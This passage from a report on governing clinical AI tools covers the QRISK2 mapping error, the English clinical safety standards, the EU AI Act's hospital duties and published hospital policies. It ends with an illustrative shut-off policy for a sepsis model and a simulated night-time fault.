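The fault lay in translating between the diagnosis codes that QRISK2 used (Read 2) and those that SystmOne used (CTV3). Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that TPP then made errors in mapping the rest. The calculator could therefore overlook or misread part of a patient's history and still show a believable percentage.

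Each party could have checked its own part and found nothing wrong. The online version was unaffected, so ClinRisk's calculator worked. TPP's system filled in the form and displayed a result. The GP had no reason to doubt a score of 9 percent. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the history by hand would have got a score free of the mapping error, according to the NHS letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full* (2016). Anyone could therefore have caught the fault by scoring a few dozen patients twice, once from the record and once by hand. The equivalent row in a hospital's hazard log is "a diagnosis in the record does not reach the model". It needs one named owner, because the developer, the record vendor and the hospital can each assume that another has tested the connection.

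The shut-off went well. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, directed it. GPs who opened the tool saw that it was "disabled until further notice" and got directions to the online version to use instead. By 9 June TPP had corrected the mappings, and MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients low.

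The review of past scores was much larger. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most errors were small, but a small error matters near a treatment threshold. Guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients with a risk above 10 percent if lifestyle changes weren't enough. A patient whose true risk was 10.5 percent might not have been offered statins because the screen showed 9.5 percent.

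NHS England's clinical directors told GPs to begin with patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20 percent to 20 percent or more. Patients already on statins whose new score fell below 10 percent were harder to advise. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their untreated score should have been. The new scores also used current data, and some had risen only because the patient was older. A reviewer would need the inputs as they stood on the day of the original score to separate the software's error from these changes.

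### The revision of the standards, and AI

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 and ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach to the revision. The 2018 versions remain in force until it replaces them.

The 2018 versions of the two standards contain little about AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* accepts that AI brings risks the current standards don't adequately address. All the focus groups named AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after launch. As of July 2026, NHS England's regulatory guidance for AI and digital products still directs developers and hospitals to the same two standards. Some NHS trusts have gone further. RDaSH, in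 northern England, includes an assessment of decision support in its safety case procedure. An English hospital with a predictive tool should add the hazards that the 2018 versions leave out, starting with dataset shift, automation bias and unannounced changes to the model.

NHS England's review explains that NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a looser duty than having to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply (in force since July 2025) and extended it to IT suppliers (since February 2026). NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

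The focus groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and to be stricter for riskier products. They also wanted better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring the standards. Most of the deployed systems in the study had neither safety case, so enforcing the standards would probably achieve more than rewording them.

### The EU AI Act, article by article

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the developer (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale.

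| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For the laboratory feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Developer | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the tool's life, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer analyses the hazard and builds in the message to IT |
| 13, instructions for use | Developer | Describe the purpose, accuracy, known risks, required inputs and oversight measures | The instructions list the results the tool needs |
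| 14, human oversight | Developer, with some measures left to the hospital | Let people interpret, disregard and override output, and halt the system in a safe state | Stopping the tool also removes the last score from the screen |
| 26, use | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor, inform, suspend and keep logs | IT answers the message, and staff stop relying on the tool |
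| 73, serious incidents | Developer | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Different rules apply if the tool is a medical device |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act matters most for a hospital's policy. The hospital must assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, even without proof of a fault. "Risk" here is a term from product safety law and means danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so ordinary false alarms don't count. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the developer immediately, then the market surveillance authority.

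The Act doesn't specify who may suspend a tool at night, how staff should work without it or when they may restart it. It requires hospitals to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. The QRISK2 fault lasted seven years, so a hospital that kept only the legal minimum would have lost nearly all the evidence.

For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Deaths and injuries go through the reporting system for medical devices. A policy that copies the 15-day limit from Article 73 for a sepsis tool may therefore cite the wrong law. The medical technology part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal to extend the device-law deadline for certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days.

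### The new dates, and what they mean for medical devices

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
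| Medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that lawfully put a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should ask a lawyer which date applies to it. Every hospital that uses AI must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of these systems, but the Omnibus softened this duty so that hospitals no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

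Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and device law. A group of member states led by Germany wanted to leave such products to their own sector's law, but negotiators agreed to this only for machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The compromise for devices lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where device law protects patients equally well, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit.

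This range includes the developer's risk management, instructions and oversight features. It excludes Article 26, so the Commission can't use this power to reduce the hospital's duties. A hospital can start on its monitoring and suspension rules now, even though the exact form of the developer's documents may change.

The same December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). If legislators did this by treating devices as they now treat machinery, most of the Act, including Article 26, would no longer apply directly to devices. The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class. A tool that no longer needed assessment by a notified body could then drop out of the Act's high-risk category unless Annex III lists its use.

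### What each system leaves the hospital to write

| | England | EU, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital gets from the developer | Hazard log and safety case, on request | Instructions for use |
| What the developer can keep back | Anything the safety documents don't need | The full risk management file |
| What the hospital has to produce | Its own hazard log and safety case | Assigned overseers, monitoring, and rules for suspending and reporting |
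| Who checks | No central body | Notified bodies before sale, authorities afterwards |

The English system gives hospitals better information about how a tool could fail. In the laboratory example, an English hospital can see that the developer's low risk rating depends on someone answering a message. An EU hospital would learn from the instructions that the tool sends the message, but might never see the rating or the assumption behind it, because the full technical documentation under the Act is meant for authorities and notified bodies.

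The EU rules give hospitals firmer rights and duties than England's standards do. Developers must build in a way to halt the tool, and hospitals must suspend a tool that is dangerous. Low compliance in England shows what can happen when nobody checks, but there is no evidence yet that the EU's checks work better.

If a hospital substantially changes a high-risk system, the Act can treat it as the new provider, which brings more duties. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must then give the hospital its technical documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes. A hospital that tunes a sepsis model on its own patients' data should ask a lawyer whether this is a substantial change, since it may not be if the developer planned for tuning in the original approval.

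Hospitals outside England can use these documents too. A developer that sells its tool in England should already have a DCB0129 hazard log, so an American hospital can ask for a copy. Sending one takes the developer almost no extra work.

### The cost, and the risk of useless paperwork

Critics of the AI Act say the burden of complying with it keeps useful tools from patients. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026) reports complaints about heavy documentation, overlap with device law, missing technical standards and growing liability. Its main example is OpenEvidence, a generative AI service for doctors, which has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company says it can't realistically meet the obligations for high-risk systems. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference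 in Barcelona also called for a simpler framework for health care AI.

The EU has accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledges in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Besides the new dates, the regulation offers smaller companies a simpler form for technical documentation. OpenEvidence's departure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company left before any high-risk duty applied and the explanation is its own. The complaint about overlap is stronger for developers, who may have to document the same risk under two laws, than for hospitals, because device law is mostly about manufacturers and duplicates little of Article 26.

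In England, hospitals do part of the safety work. Suppose a trust has 49 systems, the median in the study by Oskrochi and colleagues, and has both safety cases for a quarter of them. It has about 37 systems left to assess or complete. If each takes a clinical safety officer five working days, an invented but plausible figure, the backlog is 185 days, or most of a year's work for one person. A large trust can manage that, but the officer should start with tools that trigger treatment or that staff rely on to find sick patients. The focus groups similarly suggested stricter rules for riskier products.

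The objection that these documents may not make anyone safer is harder to answer. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that hospitals copied from one another, barely adapted from a template or never updated after a system changed. Officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training. The study didn't measure harm, so it can't show that hospitals with more safety cases have fewer incidents. Oskrochi and colleagues argue that having no safety case is still a sign of poor practice. That seems right, but merely having one is a low standard, and a regulator that only counts documents would encourage more copying.

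A hospital can check its own hazard log in an afternoon. The safety officer picks a few of the most serious hazards and asks each owner when someone last tested the control. For the laboratory feed, a good answer is "we cut the test feed on 3 March at 02:00, and IT rang the ward after 20 minutes". If the owner has left, or nobody knows which phone should ring, the officer should raise the recorded remaining risk to what it would be with no control.

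## Published hospital policies and a worked draft

A hospital writing such rules can start from several published documents. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, handles safety reports about AI, and they advise other hospitals on what to plan for. Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) is a form with tick boxes and blanks, and the institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains how to fill it in. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025.

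| | Joyce and colleagues | Kansas Health Institute | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to distrust a tool | Hospitals set safety limits before launch; Duke's safety reports have an AI flag | Clinicians may override any alert; leaders review alerts at least twice a year | Hospitals check tools more often if they affect clinical decisions |
| How to find the cause | Named owners and an AI reviewer investigate | The developer reports a failure within 24 hours | Hospital and developer tell each other about changes and faults |
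| Who may shut it off | A plan for "pausing or disabling" the tool, with no one named | Chief medical officer or IT director | Not covered |
| What replaces it | A "substitute workflow" | Covered for note-taking tools, not for alerts | Not covered |
| Left blank | Numerical limits, night-time authority | Limits for the alert rate, night-time authority, conditions for restarting | Numerical limits and everything about shut-off |

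### Reports, overrides and limits

Duke added its AI flag to the existing safety reporting system, so staff don't have to learn a second form. Each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the owners in the usual investigation. They record the severity, cause and repair, even if nobody was harmed. Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a score that disrupts the ward's routine, are stored separately. Dashboards show the number, severity and location of each tool's problems.

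This flag would have helped at the Brigham, where ordinary users knew about malfunctions that safety leaders had never heard of. But it works only if someone realises that a tool was involved. A nurse whose patient received antibiotics late may not know that the sepsis tool should have alerted. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that a report may not mention the tool, and say that some health systems have an AI specialist review every report that might involve one. For a sepsis tool, a hospital could also check every report of late sepsis treatment for a missing alert. Economou works in Duke's AI governance programme, and the paper gives no figures on whether the flag finds faults sooner.

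The Kansas template lets clinicians override any alert "without penalty and without requiring documentation of the reason". That protects staff and saves time, and the Kansas Health Institute recommends it for most hospitals. But the hospital may lose reasons that would reveal a fault, as they did with the insulin alert. A hospital can get most of the benefits of both approaches by making the reason optional for a rejected alert and requiring one line in the chart only when a nurse holds a treatment.

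A review of alerts every six months is too slow to be the main safeguard. In 2020, the alert rate at 24 hospitals more than doubled within five weeks. The template does include a useful check that the other documents lack, in which reviewers compare the number of alerts with the staff on duty, particularly at night, because the tool's designers may have assumed a larger team.

None of these documents sets a limit for the alert rate or positive predictive value, or shows hospitals how to calculate one from their own data.

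### Investigation and shut-off

The published advice is more detailed on approving tools than on investigating them. At Bryan Health, a health system described by Joyce and colleagues, five groups assess each proposed tool. Each group has its own 12 questions, so a full review before launch has 60 questions. Bryan is still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch.

The most useful advice on investigation is about who should be involved. Joyce and colleagues want every tool to have a technology owner inside the hospital, even if an outside company built it, and some hospitals give this job to someone in IT. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI want hospitals to be told about model changes that might require an extra check. None of the documents lists troubleshooting checks in order, so a hospital has to add its own sequence.

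The Kansas Health Institute gives the clearest rules for shutting off a tool. If one performs badly or endangers patients, the chief medical officer may order "immediate suspension pending review". The IT director may do the same for a technical or security fault, and must tell the chief medical officer within 24 hours.

However, this rule is in the companion guide. The template's section on taking tools out of service covers only planned retirement, so a hospital could complete it and still have no rule for an emergency. The template also tells staff to inform the chief nursing officer within one hour of an event that may have harmed a patient, but the chief nursing officer isn't one of the two people who can suspend the tool. The template has an option for a fallback procedure when note-taking software loses its connection, but none for when sepsis alerts stop. A hospital can easily close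 these gaps by copying the suspension rule into its policy, allowing someone who is on site at night to suspend the tool, and attaching a paper form for sepsis screening.

After publishing their guidance, the Coalition for Health AI released governance playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The certification's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. None of the five headings mentions shut-off, though the detailed standards may cover it. The certificate is not evidence that a particular sepsis tool works, because the Joint Commission assesses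 the organisation, not the AI products it uses.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In 2023, 61 percent of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. The figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study of more than 2,400 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

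Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, have figures for the following year as well:

| Hospitals with predictive AI that checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
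| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The Health Affairs figures for 2023 are close to that year's "all or most" column. The share of hospitals that tested at least some models was much higher, at 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias, and hardly changed in 2024. So the improvement came mainly from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more of them.

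Even the 2024 figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. They come from a survey that one person, usually the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital. Only about half of the hospitals responded, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. A hospital that read 50 charts before launch can give the same answer on accuracy as one that runs a full test every month. The "don't know" answers are also worrying, because if the person who knows most about a hospital's software can't say whether anyone monitors its models, a nurse is unlikely to know whom to tell about a strange score.

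Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals in larger systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test tools locally. Small rural hospitals may need local tests more, because developers often train and validate tools on data from large urban health systems.

### What a hospital without data scientists can do

A small hospital can run a basic accuracy test with a spreadsheet. One nurse or doctor reads the charts of the last 100 patients the tool flagged and records how many had sepsis. The same person then reads the charts of the last 50 patients with sepsis and records how many had an alert before treatment began. At ten minutes a chart, this takes 25 hours.

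The results will be rough. If the tool really catches 60 percent of sepsis cases, a sample of 50 cases will usually give a result between 46 and 74 percent. If a quarter of its alerts are correct, a sample of 100 alerts will usually give a result between 17 and 33 percent. Samples of this size can reveal a tool that misses most cases, but not a small decline in performance. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month would need ten months to collect 50.

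The same method doesn't work for bias. With ten sepsis cases in a patient group, a tool that catches 60 percent of cases could flag from three to nine of them by chance. The hospital needs data on more cases from the developer or other hospitals with the same tool. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results for certain imaging tools and reports back to each participating hospital. A similar registry for sepsis tools would help small hospitals most.

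Small hospitals can also ask the developer to do some of the work. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest asking before purchase whether the developer will test or tune the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. They also accept monitoring by the developer or the record vendor. That is reasonable for routine charts, but the developer has an interest in good results, so someone at the hospital should still read a sample of cases. The Kansas Health Institute advises hospitals to ask whether anyone has tested the tool in rural or low-volume settings and to file the answer even if it is "not tested". It also warns against treating sparse local data as a sign of low risk, because people who live far from care may use it less even if they are no healthier.

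Staffing is harder to solve. Joyce and colleagues want the people who oversee a tool to be separate from those who run it, if possible, but in a hospital with 25 beds one person may hold both jobs. The Kansas Health Institute accepts this as long as the hospital writes down who does what and names a backup for critical functions. Two neighbouring hospitals could provide some independence by reviewing each other's test results once a year.

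A hospital can have shut-off rules without a data scientist. It needs a phone list, someone on site with authority, an IT contact who knows which setting to change, and a paper form.

### A one-page policy for an invented hospital

The policy below is an illustration and has not been tested. It is written for an invented hospital that has 300 beds, about 250 patients on a normal night, ten adult wards, an emergency department and 40 sepsis cases a month. Its only predictive tool is a sepsis model from its health record vendor. The model normally sends 25 alerts a day, or 10 for every 100 patients. The duty lead is the nursing supervisor at night and the tool owner during the day.

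| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | This policy covers the sepsis tool on all adult wards and in the emergency department. An alert means "assess this patient now" and never starts treatment by itself. The lack of an alert does not rule out sepsis. |
| 2. Owner | The sepsis coordinator owns the tool. The clinical informatics nurse is the deputy. |
| 3. Documents | The owner keeps the model card, the list of inputs with units, the contract, the alert threshold, the hazard log and 30 reference cases. The laboratory, pharmacy and IT email the owner before changing any input on the list. |
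| 4. Override | Clinicians may reject an alert without giving a reason. A nurse may hold sepsis treatment that looks unsafe if she calls the doctor at once and records why. The hospital will not discipline anyone who does this in good faith. |
| 5. Review triggers | The owner reviews the tool if the seven-day alert rate is below 7 or above 13 per 100 patients per day, if two wards make the same complaint in a week, if one report suggests harm, or before an input changes. The system messages IT on call after an hour without scores, or if a fifth of the values for any input are missing. |
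| 6. Troubleshooting | Staff report absurd or missing scores to the duty lead and IT on call. IT saves the case, looks for other affected patients, then checks the data feed and recent changes. If more than one patient is affected, IT calls the developer's night line. |
| 7. Shut-off | The duty lead may order silent mode for any written reason and must do so if three patients who look well score above 90. If she does not answer within ten minutes, the senior doctor on site decides. IT carries out the order within 15 minutes. It expires after 24 hours unless the owner extends it. |
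| 8. Fallback | The duty lead phones every ward. Within an hour, nurses start paper screening of emergency patients, new admissions and anyone whose vital signs have changed, and repeat it every four hours. They screen everyone else during routine observations. The form allows nurses to order a lactate test. |
| 9. Look-back | Within two working days, the patient safety office lists all patients with a false alert or sepsis between the start of the fault and the restart, and begins reading their charts. The hospital keeps scores and inputs for ten years. |
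| 10. Restart | The owner and a senior ward doctor sign after IT has repaired the cause, the saved and reference cases score correctly, and the tool has run in silent mode for 24 hours without errors. The rapid response nurse reads the silent scores every two hours. Alerts return in two stages. |
| 11. Drills | Twice a year, at night, the duty lead orders a shut-off in the test system and phones every ward. The owner records the times. |

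The hospital would base the alert limits in clause 5 on data from its own past weeks, as in the earlier calculation for Michigan's sepsis tool. Clause 10 is in line with *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a framework for tools used around surgery. The framework recommends setting criteria in advance for when a tool needs repair or temporary withdrawal, and validating the tool again before staff resume relying on it.

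Clause 8 limits paper screening to priority groups because a full round of 250 patients, at three minutes each, would take 12.5 hours of nursing time. If the priority groups include about 60 patients, a round would take three hours, or roughly 16 minutes for each ward and the emergency department.

### One night under the draft

At 01:00, IT installs an update to the link between the laboratory and the patient record. While a blood test is still in progress, the updated link sends a platelet count of zero instead of leaving the field empty. Platelets help blood clot, and a very low count can indicate organ dysfunction in sepsis, so the tool gives extremely high scores to patients who are only waiting for a result.

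| Time | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A nurse sees scores of 97 and 95 for two patients who are sleeping comfortably. She examines both, finds no sign of infection and rejects the alerts. | 4 |
| 02:05 | She rings the duty lead and IT on call. IT saves both cases. | 6 |
| 02:15 | The duty lead phones two other wards and hears of four more well patients with scores above 90. She orders silent mode and writes "high scores in well patients, cause unknown". | 7 |
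| 02:28 | IT stops the alerts. The duty lead spends the next 20 minutes phoning the wards and the emergency department. | 7, 8 |
| 03:00 | Paper screening begins. One nurse finds a woman with a fever and falling blood pressure and calls the doctor, who treats her for sepsis. | 8 |
| 03:10 | IT sees a platelet count of zero in every saved case, while the laboratory's own screen shows "in progress". The developer confirms that the model treats zero as a real result. | 6 |
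| 04:00 | IT finds the 01:00 update in the list of recent changes. The laboratory supervisor agrees to reverse it. | 6 |
| 05:00 | IT reverses the update and the scores look normal. A doctor asks for the alerts back, but the duty lead can't restart the tool alone. | 10 |
| 07:00 | Nurses repeat the paper screening, and the day shift hears about the shut-off at handover. | 8 |
| 08:00 | The tool owner takes over and runs the saved and reference cases, which score correctly. The rapid response nurse is reading the silent scores. | 10 |
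| 10:00 | The patient safety office starts its list, beginning with patients who had alerts after 01:00. | 9 |
| 16:00 | The shut-off would expire at 02:15, in the middle of the silent run, so the owner extends it. | 7 |
| 09:00 next day | The owner and a senior ward doctor sign. Alerts return in the emergency department and on two wards. | 10 |
| 13:00 next day | Alerts return on the other eight wards. | 10 |

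The most important decision is the duty lead's choice at 02:15 to shut off the alerts without knowing the cause. If she had waited until 05:00, 120 morning blood tests would have been starting, and the tool could have sent 120 false alerts. Assessing them at three minutes each would have taken six hours of nursing time.

An unnecessary shut-off would have done much less harm. In eight hours, this hospital expects 0.44 sepsis cases. A tool with 60 percent sensitivity would flag 0.27 of them, and if a fifth of flagged patients have not yet had timely antibiotics, as at Michigan, the alerts might matter for 0.05 patients. The duty lead could shut the tool off unnecessarily on about 19 nights before one patient lost a useful alert, even if nobody screened on paper. This is a good reason to let her act on suspicion, as long as the shut-off is short.

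The look-back review should also be small, because the last wards go without alerts for about 34 hours and the hospital expects two sepsis cases in that time. Reviewers can read both charts in full, then check whether anyone received antibiotics or fluids because of a false alert between 01:00 and 02:28.

Under the Kansas documents, the nurse could have rejected the alerts just as easily. If the charge nurse thought patients might be harmed, she would have had to tell the chief nursing officer within an hour. Someone would then have had to reach the chief medical officer or the IT director to suspend the tool. Neither document requires anyone to phone the wards or start paper screening, so the woman with the fever would have depended on routine observations. A hospital could fill these gaps in its own version, and the companion guide requires a name and number for every emergency contact.

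### Where the draft would fail

The draft's automatic input check misses this fault. Clause 5 makes the system warn IT when values are missing, but it doesn't treat a platelet count of zero as missing. The check should also look for impossible values and sudden changes in the usual range. IT could then have known about the problem well before the nurse called.

Clause 3 also fails, because it requires notice but not a reply. The laboratory emailed the tool owner about the update, but she was off that week and nobody read the message. A better clause would bar IT from installing the change until the owner or deputy has replied and tested it on the reference cases in the test system. Those cases would also have to include a patient whose blood test is still in progress, or the update would pass the test.

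A less obvious fault might not trigger any clause. If an error added five false alerts a day, the rate would rise from 10 to 12 per 100 patients, which is within the limits, so staff could answer 150 extra alerts a month without anyone starting a review. Lost alerts are more dangerous. If half of all alerts disappeared, the seven-day rate would take five days to drop below 7, and six or seven patients would develop sepsis in that time. The monthly measures of positive predictive value and missed cases described earlier would eventually reveal such faults, but the one-page draft does not include those measures.

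The deputy named in clause 7 is likely to be busy at the same time as the duty lead, because the nursing supervisor and the senior doctor both go to cardiac arrests. The charge nurse in the emergency department would be a safer deputy, because she usually stays in her department and sees many of the tool's alerts.

If the fault had occurred on a Friday night, the two people who have to sign for the restart might not have been available until Monday. In three days without alerts, there would be about four sepsis cases, and the tool would normally flag two or three of them. Both signers therefore need deputies who work weekends. The rapid response nurse also needs cover, since she can't read silent scores while she is treating a patient.

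The draft also doesn't say who would do the paper screening in a long outage. The screening would take 378 hours of nursing time over three weeks, at three hours a round and six rounds a day.

The drills test how fast staff carry out a shut-off, but not whether they notice that one is needed. The owner could test this by showing night nurses ten printed screens, two with absurd scores and one with no score, and asking whom they would call.
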